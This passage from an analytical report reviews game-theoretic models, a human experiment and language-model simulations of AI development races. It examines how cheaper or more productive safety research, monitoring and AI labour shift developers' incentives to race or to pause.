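Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar effect in a different game. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. When the better-placed state is almost sure to win, there are sharp boundaries between the conditions in which racing is rational and those in which pausing is. Moderate uncertainty about who would win blurs these boundaries and makes pausing rational in a wider range of conditions, because neither state can be confident that racing would succeed.

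So reducing the delay without eliminating it helps little if the first developer to finish takes everything, but it helps a lot if a small lead often doesn't decide the race.

### When the prize is far off

In a distant race, W is so large that the prize adds almost nothing to the gain per round. Developers then care mainly about current income, and the cost of safety comes straight out of it. Without detection, the collective threshold is 2c/b, and always-safe play is risk-dominant against always-unsafe play when

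p_r > (4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)) / (b(1 + 3s)).

With b = 4 and s = 1.5, cutting c from 1 to 0.1 lowers the collective threshold from 0.50 to 0.05 and the adoption threshold from 0.64 to 0.23. Here, cheap labour achieves most of what its supporters hope for. Even if safety is free (c = 0), the adoption threshold is still 0.18, because an unsafe developer takes 60 percent of each round's income against a safe rival.

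Most real races probably lie in between. The next table applies the published payoffs, with B = 10,000 and no detection, to races of different lengths. Each cell gives the threshold before and after c falls from 1 to 0.1.

| Rounds W | Prize per round | Collective threshold | Adoption threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 → 0.33 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.73 → 0.60 |
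| Very many | almost 0 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.64 → 0.23 |

When the prize per round equals the ordinary income per round, as in the middle row, a tenfold discount has a moderate effect. The same drop in the price of safety research could therefore change the behaviour of a company that expects to live on product sales for decades, but not that of a company that expects to win or lose everything within a few years. The effect depends on what each company believes about the timescale, whether or not that belief is correct. Han and colleagues point to surveys in which AI experts disagree widely about the timescale.

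Detection also matters in a distant race. With c = 1 and a 50 percent chance of detection in each round, safe play is risk-dominant whatever the probability of a setback, so monitoring would increase adoption more than a tenfold cut in cost.

Distant races can also have too much caution, at least from the developers' point of view. Without detection, conditionally safe play spreads against unsafe play once p_r exceeds c/b, which is 0.25 for c = 1. But until p_r reaches 0.50, developers would earn more if they all skipped safety. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in such races. The calculation leaves out losses to the public, so that advice would be dangerous if setbacks harmed the public. Cheaper safety nearly removes the conflict, because at c = 0.1 it exists only for p_r between 0.025 and 0.05.

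### People playing the race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Players earned from 0.6 to 2.4 units per round, as shown in the first table of this section.

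Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, for an average of nine rounds. When the race ended, the player further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had always played unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback, and one who had played unsafe half of the time faced half that risk. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A setback cost the winner all earnings from the race. Losers faced no such risk and kept what they had earned in each round.

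A race takes equally long for both players, so speed affects only who wins. If players could choose only between always safe and always unsafe, the collective threshold would be 0.13 and the adoption threshold about 0.66. The three risk levels therefore cover a case where unsafe play is better for both players, a case where unsafe play should spread although safe play would be better for both, and a case where safe play should spread. Cutting the cost of safe play from 1 unit to 0.1 would lower the adoption threshold only to 0.57, because it would save about 8 units over nine rounds, while the prize is 100.

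The participants responded much less to the risk than these thresholds suggest. From the second round on, they played unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and its difference from the other two groups was small and only just statistically significant. They had preregistered the prediction that people would play safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, but the data did not support it. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. In the evolutionary model the researchers fitted to the experiment, unsafe play almost disappears at the highest risk when imitation is strong.

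The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one regression, the odds that a participant played unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the worry that one company's shortcuts lead others to take shortcuts too, although the association doesn't prove that one move caused the next.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of playing unsafe next, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the regression left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those in front slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The researchers chose the analyses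 behind all these findings after seeing that their registered predictions had failed.

A game like this can show that competition for a prize is enough to make ordinary people take risks, even if they are not unusually reckless and do not misunderstand AI. It can also reveal reactions that a formula omits, such as answering a rival's shortcut with one's own. We cannot use it to estimate how often a company would skip a safety test, because the participants were individuals playing for a few pounds over about twenty minutes, and they knew the exact risk. Companies have to guess the risk, and their decisions also involve boards, employees, regulators and reputations. The setback in the game harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. The most important limitation for this report is that every group had the same cost of safety and the same speed advantage.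 A direct test would lower the cost for some players and shorten the delay for others.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 sequences of moves from each of seven OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models with the moves of the 340 people who had finished the earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, the people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

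The models also responded differently to the risk of a setback. As the maximum risk rose from 10 to 60 to 90 percent, Gemini-3-Flash cut its unsafe play from 100 to 72 to 54 percent, but GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent. Each model kept to a fairly narrow range of behaviour, while the people varied across almost the whole range. Even a model that matches the human average, as GPT-5.4-nano nearly does, is therefore a poor stand-in for a group of people.

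Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Language models may thus make some apparently strategic moves after losing track of the race. It remains unclear how well the seven models kept track.

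In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent, so its position made little difference. Changing the instructions to describe the company's executive as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious had a much larger effect, raising unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. Under the more risk-seeking descriptions, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe moves put players in the lead.

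## What rivals do when safety research becomes more productive

In Han and colleagues' model of the race, developers choose between working safely and unsafely, and nothing they learn during the race makes the technology less dangerous. Two models from the autumn of 2026 let safety knowledge grow while developers choose how fast to go. When that knowledge grows faster, developers in one model use part of the extra safety to speed up, while those in the other find it easier to hold back.

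### Safety knowledge and two kinds of hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows competing AI labs through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Throughout the period, each lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research in fixed proportions. At what Gan calls full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute and safety research 5 percent, and the period lasts 18 months.

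Better AI speeds up AI research, so the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half only three. Moderate slowing adds relatively little time because total compute doubles every six months whatever a lab does, so a slower lab reaches the later stages with more chips. Halving the research share moves the end only from month 18 to month 22.

The hazard at any moment is

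(h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where v is the speed at which capability is growing and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h, is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in use. The second is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Both h and k depend on how capable the model is.

Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by the safety yield σ, which is 0.086 in Gan's calibration. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S and multiplies the hazard at every later stage by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. A slower lab reaches each stage with more knowledge but also spends longer there, exposed to the state hazard. If σ were zero, delay would only prolong that exposure, and even a perfectly coordinated industry would have no reason to slow down.

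Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed, with state and step hazard contributing equally. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

### What a month of delay must save

The labs compete for a commercial prize, which the first to finish is more likely, but not certain, to win. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how strongly the market rewards being early. With κ at 0.075, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together. Each lab also has a business worth B, and the prize is worth 3B. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and all the businesses.

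Suppose three labs are tied and one considers finishing a month earlier, which would raise its chance of winning from 33.3 to about 35 percent. The lab currently expects to end up with 2B (a third of the prize plus its own business), and the better odds would add 0.05B, or 2.5 percent. Receiving everything a month sooner would add another 0.25 percent, because Gan discounts the future at 3 percent a year. Finishing a month earlier would therefore increase the value of what the lab expects to receive by 2.75 percent.

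Haste also adds danger, but one lab's haste adds only a third as much as haste by all three. If all three labs waited a month and the total hazard H fell by V, one lab waiting alone would lower it by V/3. The lab waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. For N labs, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could lose, one half in this example.

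A rule that slowed every lab equally would not change their chances of winning. The labs would then take the whole hazard into account and accept a month's delay whenever V was at least r, or 0.25 percent, while a racing lab accepts one only if V is at least 33 times that.

These percentages refer to the summed hazard H, not to the probability of catastrophe. Lowering H by 0.083 reduces a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to about 73 percent. A racing lab facing a 75 percent probability will therefore not delay by a month if the delay would lower that probability by less than about two percentage points.

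| | Compute for capability research | Months of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan also removes the two causes of the race one at a time. If the prize went to a random lab, regardless of speed, three labs would spend 0.33 percent of their compute on capability research and the risk would be 12 percent. If the prize still rewarded speed but each lab counted all the hazard its own research adds, they would spend 3.1 percent and the risk would be 33 percent. Either cause alone produces far less racing than both together, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will speed up for a third of the reward it would otherwise need.

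### How much of the safety gain labs give back

In the next table, Gan varies the safety yield and keeps the rest of the technology and the prize the same. The second column gives the risk if labs kept 50 percent of their compute on capability research. The third and fourth columns show what racing labs do instead.

| Safety yield (1 = baseline) | Risk at unchanged speed | Research share labs choose | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
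|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

Doubling the yield would cut the risk from 75 to 32 percent if the labs did not react, but because they do, it falls only to 44 percent. Across the three higher yields, their reaction offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. This is risk compensation, but milder than in the model by Trager and others, where competition can cancel the whole benefit. With the doubled yield, the labs put all the compute not reserved for safety into capability research, so they cannot go any faster. If they could, they would offset more of the gain.

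Labs speed up when safety research improves because less danger remains for another month of waiting to remove. If we ignore the extra exposure that waiting brings, safety research shrinks a danger t months away to e^(−σt) of its original size by the time it arrives. Another month of waiting removes roughly a fraction σ of what is left, or about σe^(−σt) of the original danger. For a danger 15 months away, that is 2.4 percent at the baseline yield and 1.3 percent at twice the yield. The benefit of waiting another month therefore falls by nearly half, while the reward for finishing early stays the same.

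The effect is stronger for a slow industry, whose dangers lie further ahead. In Gan's calibration, a 10 percent increase in yield lowers the value of a month by 2 percent for racing labs and by 33 percent for labs under the common rule. The common rule therefore also allows more research when the yield rises, but risk under the rule still falls.

The model measures compute rather than working hours, so an hourly price can't be converted directly into a yield, but its formula for safety effort allows a rough estimate. In that formula, half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If cheap AI labour had the same effect as ten times the safety compute, safety knowledge would grow 2.1 times as fast, close to the last row of the table. Doubling the rate again would require a much larger discount.

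Under Gan's common rule, the risk is 6 percent at the original yield, far lower than in the race at twice the yield. But that rule almost halts capability research and makes takeoff last more than four years longer. A version that limits the delay to one year leaves a risk of 47 percent, slightly higher than in the race at twice the yield. In this model, doubling the yield of safety research therefore reduces risk about as much as a binding one-year slowdown, and governments may find the doubling easier to achieve.

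In the table, the higher yield applies from the first day, but automated researchers may become good only as AI improves. At full speed, doubling the yield for only the last three months would cut the hazard at the end by 23 percent, compared with 79 percent for doubling it from the start. The late doubling would also make the last months of waiting more valuable, so labs might speed up less in response. Gan's formula can represent a rising yield, but the calibration keeps it constant.

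### Larger safety shares and the White House Accord

Gan also models a requirement that every lab devote more compute to safety. When the required share is 10 percent, racing labs raise capability research from 50 to 59 percent of their compute, and the risk falls to 67.5 percent. When it is 25 percent, they put all the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk falls to 54 percent. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had not sped up, so the speedup again cancels about a quarter of the reduction. The labs get the extra compute for both kinds of research by taking it from customers. The model leaves out what those customers pay, so a real company would find the transfer much harder.

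These figures are relevant to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

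Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from finishing early. The audits could still lower the risk by leading labs to do more or better safety research, and the results for larger safety shares and higher yields suggest roughly how much. Turning the accord into law would make the controls compulsory, but each lab would still choose its own speed. The model does not include the audits themselves, so Gan cannot use it to determine whether they would catch a dangerous system before release, which may be their main benefit.

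### When only one lab slows down

When one lab restrains itself, its rivals follow only partway. If one of the three labs cuts capability research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction if all three labs followed the rule. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar share. A lab that limits itself to 10 percent lowers the risk to 68 percent, while the same limit for all three would lower it to 52 percent.

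When one lab in a nearly level race shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with their existing businesses and speed up if it is small. With three labs, the threshold is a prize worth three times a lab's existing business, which is also the baseline value.

Publishing discoveries changes labs' incentives more than restraint does. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger that every lab faced in full. Gan shows that labs would then choose the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publication also helps foreign rivals, which are not in the model. Publishing only safety findings would not have this effect, since labs could still get ahead on capability.

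### How much depends on the calibration

Nobody has measured how strongly the market for advanced AI rewards a head start. Gan sets the strength of this reward, κ, to match an assumption that racing labs spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research. The 8.3 percent threshold follows from that assumption, so it can't be used as evidence for it. Halving κ lowers the capability research share to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent, so a weaker reward for being early would help almost as much as doubling the safety yield.

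The results also depend on the assumed level of danger. The estimates of how much safety labs give back all assume a full-speed risk of 75 percent. When Gan refits the model to a risk of 25 percent, a racing lab accepts a month's delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 1.7 percent, about seven times what the common rule requires. The rule would cut the risk to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the 75 percent case. The prize accounts for 44 percent of the difference between racing and coordination, down from 65 percent, when Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed.

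The calibration fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because the danger is then so small that labs would spend more than half their compute on capability research even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from advanced AI at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the full-speed risk should be higher, but perhaps still below the 12 percent or so that the model needs.

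Gan also fixes each lab's safety share. A lab that could choose its share would move all its customer compute into safety, because the model includes no income from customers. The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* covers how labs divide compute between customers and research.

### Two firms that watch each other

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and cannot respond to what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's capability. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full-speed racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The firms cannot influence this threshold.

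There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a common hazard, which may increase the further that firm is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's.

The basic conditions are easiest to see when the hazard has the same value λ everywhere above the threshold. Start with two equal firms exactly on it. If they pace, they advance at speed g without risk, and their profits grow at g(α − β). If they race, their profits grow at α − β but they face the hazard λ. Pacing together is therefore better for both when

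λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Now suppose one firm's rival is going to race whatever happens. By slowing from speed 1 to g, the firm escapes the hazard while it stays ahead, but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The loss is larger than before because the rival no longer slows down too. Racing remains the best reply as long as

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

Below the lower of the two values, firms that respond only to the current state of the race cannot stay on the threshold in equilibrium. Between the two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the upper value, pacing is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. For hazards that rise with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally attractive.

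In the middle range, the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, a firm with a small lead is at the threshold. If the two firms will pace together once the rival catches up, the leader does better by waiting. If the rival will race on regardless, racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader and waiting for the rival to catch up is worth 0.3396, a small difference but enough to keep a dangerous race going.

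Pacing also has to start in time. In equilibrium, tied firms pause if they are slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it, because they would lose too much growth during a long pause and remain exposed to the hazard. An improvement in safety research might therefore not slow anyone down if it came when safety was already far behind.

### Faster safety progress, lower hazard

The table shows how the two conditions change with g when α is 2 and β is 1.

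| Safety speed g | No lasting pacing if hazard is below | Racing and pacing both possible | Racing not an equilibrium if hazard is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 |

At a hazard of 0.4, the firms race if safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. At 0.7 of that speed they may either race or pace, and at 0.9 pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. Faster safety progress lets firms that stay on the threshold grow faster, so they have less to gain by racing.

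The result is less favourable in general than it is with a constant hazard. If the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress still favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is almost 1. In an example with α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, racing is an equilibrium at g = 0.5 if the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 for each unit of distance. As g approaches 1, that cutoff falls only to 4. It stays above zero because two racing firms then move away from the threshold slowly, so the danger also builds slowly, and the advantage of racing shrinks in the same proportion as its risk.

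Fudenberg and Koh also prove that a lower hazard favours racing, which matters at least as much as the result about g for automated safety research. Suppose researchers find a way to halve the harm done by systems beyond the threshold, cutting the hazard from 0.8 to 0.4, while g stays at 0.5. The firms could pace before the discovery, but lasting pacing is no longer an equilibrium after it. If the same research also raised g to 0.7, pacing would be possible again.

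Many kinds of safety research could have either effect. Better monitoring of systems that nobody fully trusts mainly lowers the hazard of going too far. Methods for establishing that a more capable system is safe raise the threshold. A research programme that produces both could push developers in either direction, depending on which it produces faster.

### Slow news and doubtful rivals

A firm can respond to its rival only if it learns what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where rivals see a firm's internal models only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret, build a lead, and keep it even after the rival discovers the deception and starts racing too.

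Under their formula, faster safety progress lets the firms keep pacing despite longer lags. With a constant hazard of 0.8 and the values of α, β and the discount rate used above, the firms can keep pacing at g = 0.5 only if the lag is no longer than a racing firm would take to double its profit while its rival stands still. At g = 0.55, the lag can be as long as the racing firm would take to multiply its profit by about 3.2. At g = 0.6, the firms can keep pacing however long the lag is. Joint racing remains an equilibrium in all three cases, so faster safety progress does not guarantee cooperation.

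In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent. The hazard comes only from advancing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before the point where the hazard outweighs the extra profit from advancing alone.

With slow news, the firms may never stop. A firm that stops first watches its rival overtake it and remains at risk until the rival notices and stops too. In a version with a constant hazard λ, racing until disaster is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes longer on average than

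(λ − α + β) / (rα).

With a discount rate r of 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, the longest average delay that still rules out such a race is 15 units of time. If safety research lowered λ to 0.6, that limit would fall to 7. Preventing a race over a less dangerous technology thus requires faster monitoring, because the firms have less to gain from getting each other to stop.

The outcome is worse when each firm thinks its rival might be a reckless type that never stops. In the example with λ = 1 and an average delay of two units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if the firms put the chance that their rival is rational below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop at once or never stop. Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes attractive. If two rational firms each put the chance at 50 percent, the probability that they race forever is at most 4 to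 5 percent.

Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always help when trust is low. It makes stopping first more rewarding, because a rational rival follows sooner, but it also means a developer loses less by racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. If there is about an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational, shortening the average delay below 2.3 units destroys the equilibrium in which both stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.6 units.

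### Why the models disagree

More productive safety research means a higher yield in Gan's model and a higher threshold speed g in Fudenberg and Koh's. A higher yield makes every speed less dangerous, while a higher g raises the fastest speed that carries no risk and so makes that speed more profitable. Gan's model has no risk-free speed, so a lab that slows down reduces its risk without eliminating it and delays its income. When Fudenberg and Koh lower the hazard and leave g unchanged, their firms become more inclined to race, as Gan's labs do when the yield rises. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether safety research reduces the risk at every speed or raises the fastest safe speed.

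Whether a lower hazard makes firms race further or stop earlier can depend on how long the danger lasts. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard depends on the highest capability reached and continues after the firms stop. Firms then stop when the profit growth from advancing is no more than λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard λ rises with capability. Firms that face a high constant risk race further because they have little future profit to protect. Lowering the hazard by the same amount at every capability level gives them more to lose, so they stop earlier.

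Lowering the hazard by a fixed proportion makes firms continue longer, whereas subtracting a fixed amount makes them stop sooner. With r = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and λ′ = 0.06, firms stop when profit growth falls to 0.20. Halving the hazard everywhere lowers this threshold to 0.15, while subtracting 0.1 everywhere raises it to 0.30. Safety knowledge in Gan's model lowers the hazard proportionally, which is one reason it leads labs to speed up.

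Another part of the difference comes from whether firms can respond to their rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm can pace as long as its rival does and race if the rival stops, and this threat can keep both pacing. Gan's labs cannot make this threat, because each commits to one research share for the whole period. Three real labs would adjust over a takeoff of 18 months or more, so Gan's model probably understates their ability to restrain each other. However, Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is. Developers who disagreed about the threshold could each believe they were pacing while their rivals believed they were racing.

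Both models assume that firms react precisely to changes in risk. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment responded more to their rival's last move than to the risk. If companies behave the same way, they will offset less of a safety gain than Gan calculates, and a rival's visible slowdown will influence them more than a reduction in risk.

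## When the same AI labour speeds up capability research

In the previous section's models, safety research becomes more productive while capability research stays the same. But AI systems that can do one kind of research can usually do much of the other. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The figure is rough because Claude itself investigated how the company carried out each task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation.

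### The same discount on both kinds of research

Suppose AI labour cuts the price of every hour of research to a tenth. A developer that buys an hour of safety research still gives up an hour of capability research, so the relative price of safety research doesn't change. Dangerous systems also arrive sooner, which leaves less time for any safety work that AI labour doesn't speed up.

The effect can be roughly calculated with the formulas in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the companion to Gan's model of racing labs. The pace of capability research and the half of safety learning that needs dedicated compute each rise with the square root of the compute they receive. In the table, AI labour makes each unit of research compute do the work of ten units, and the lab keeps 50 percent of its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety.

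| Research that gains tenfold | Months of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18 | 75% |
| Safety only | 18 | 29% |
| Both | 7.9 | 71% |
| Capability only | 7.9 | 90% |

AI labour removes more than half of the risk when it speeds up only safety research, but only four percentage points when it speeds up capability research by the same amount. The lab then accumulates safety knowledge about twice as fast but for less than half as long, so it finishes with slightly less than it would have had without AI labour. The risk still falls because the lab spends fewer months with dangerous systems in use.

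An equal speedup can also weaken the incentive to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's race between two firms, tied firms prefer pacing to racing when the hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress relative to the firms' top speed. If both speeds double, g doesn't change, but the firms give up twice as much growth in each month of pacing, so the monthly hazard has to be twice as high before they prefer to pace. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 1. This reasoning doesn't apply to danger that comes with each advance in capability, because that danger would also arrive twice as fast.

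### Two feedback loops

A developer's capability frontier is the level of the most capable system it has built. Its safety range is the level of capability up to which it knows how to make systems safe. The developer is in danger once its frontier passes that level. Treating capability as a single number and looking at one developer alone are large simplifications, but they make it easier to compare progress in capability and safety.

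In one feedback loop, more capable AI speeds up capability research, which produces still more capable AI. In a second, the same AI can extend the safety range by doing alignment research and assessing risks, and it may help people coordinate and govern the technology. To stay safe all the way to superintelligence, the developer needs the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

If AI speeds up only capability research, the safety range grows only as fast as human researchers can extend it. The developer must then hold its frontier back a long way, unless alignment turns out to be easy. This is a strong reason to automate alignment research, even if AI speeds up capability research just as much. A natural milestone is AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. A developer that reached this milestone could still fail because it ran out of time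 or put too little compute, money and staff into using the AI. Even unlimited labour of this kind might not be enough.

The same AI systems speed up both safety and capability research, so fast safety research is not reassuring by itself. The developer needs to know how much the range of capabilities it can handle safely grows with each advance in frontier capabilities.

### An example with unequal gains

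Suppose research labour becomes ten times as plentiful while compute stays fixed, and research speed is proportional to labour raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 would make research ten times as fast, and an exponent of 0 would leave its speed unchanged. If the exponent is 0.7 for safety research and 0.4 for capability research, safety research becomes 10^0.7 ≈ 5.0 times as fast and capability research 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5 times as fast.

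Suppose also that, at the old speeds, a dangerous system is 24 months away and the methods for making it safe are 36 months away. The developer would have to wait 12 months for those methods after it became able to build the system.

| Labour exponents | Safety methods ready | Dangerous system possible | Wait needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added labour | 36 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Safety 0.7, capability 0.4 | 7.2 months | 9.6 months | None |
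| Both 0.55 | 10.1 months | 6.8 months | 3.4 months |
| Safety 0.4, capability 0.7 | 14.3 months | 4.8 months | 9.5 months |

With equal exponents, the wait falls from 12 months to 3.4. But if rivals have the same AI labour, they also catch up faster. They can close a lead in 1.1 months that used to take them four, so the wait is still three times as long as the lead. In the last row, the lead shrinks to 0.8 months, and the wait is about twelve times as long.

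If labour becomes m times as plentiful, the speed-up in safety research is m^(a − b) times the speed-up in capability research, where a and b are the exponents for safety and capability. The developer in the example needs this ratio to be at least 1.5. A tenfold increase in labour achieves that if a exceeds b by 0.18, and a hundredfold increase does if a exceeds b by 0.09. A small difference between the exponents therefore matters more as AI labour becomes more abundant, whichever kind of research it favours.

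### Does safety research depend more on labour?

The hopeful case is that if chips become scarcer than labour, capability research should reach its limit before safety research, because it needs more compute as the two are done today. Capability researchers need compute for large training runs and for experiments that test whether an idea works at scale. Safety researchers can often study existing models. They can repeat an experiment quickly, and can read or alter any part of a model's internal state, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. Working out how a system might fail, or what evidence would show that it is safe, takes hardly any compute. Anthropic has also said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training.

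Capability research at least has a working estimate of the exponent. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this model, tenfold labour would make capability research 3.5 times as fast. Safety research would need an exponent of about 0.73 to remove the wait in the example. That is plausible for work done mostly by thinking, but less so for work that consists of training and testing models.

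The hopeful case also assumes that compute stays fixed. Tadepalli points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. When Tadepalli counts the compute Anthropic would have added in response, AI's share drops below half.

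Suppose, as in Greenblatt's model, that the exponents of labour and compute add up to 1. In the favourable case, the compute exponent is then 0.3 for safety research and 0.6 for capability research. If capability research gets 3.2 times as much compute and safety research gets no more, both become five times as fast and safety loses its advantage. If compute grows equally for both, a tenfold increase cancels the advantage. At a doubling every six months, these increases would take about 10 and 20 months. That pace is fast, but Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure matched it in the year to mid-2026, rising from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, according to figures in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

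AI could also choose better experiments, which would make compute less of a limit on research. In the favourable case, this would help capability research more than safety research, because capability research has the larger compute exponent.

Suppose AI doubled what researchers learn from each unit of compute. Capability research would then go 3.8 times as fast instead of 2.5, and safety research 6.2 times as fast instead of 5.0. The ratio of the safety speedup to the capability speedup would drop from 2.0 to about 1.6, just above the 1.5 that the developer needs. A second doubling would lower it to 1.3. So even a lasting chip shortage might not hold capability research back enough to keep the ratio above what the developer needs.

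AI labour also uses compute, since every AI researcher runs on chips. In the July week when safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute, AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes. A company that is short of chips must decide whether its next AI researcher will work on safety or capabilities.

An AI researcher may also contribute more to capability research, where researchers can often tell at once from a test score whether a change worked. Much safety research is harder to check. If AI increased effective labour tenfold in capability research but less than 3.7-fold in safety research, safety research would speed up less, even with the favourable exponents.

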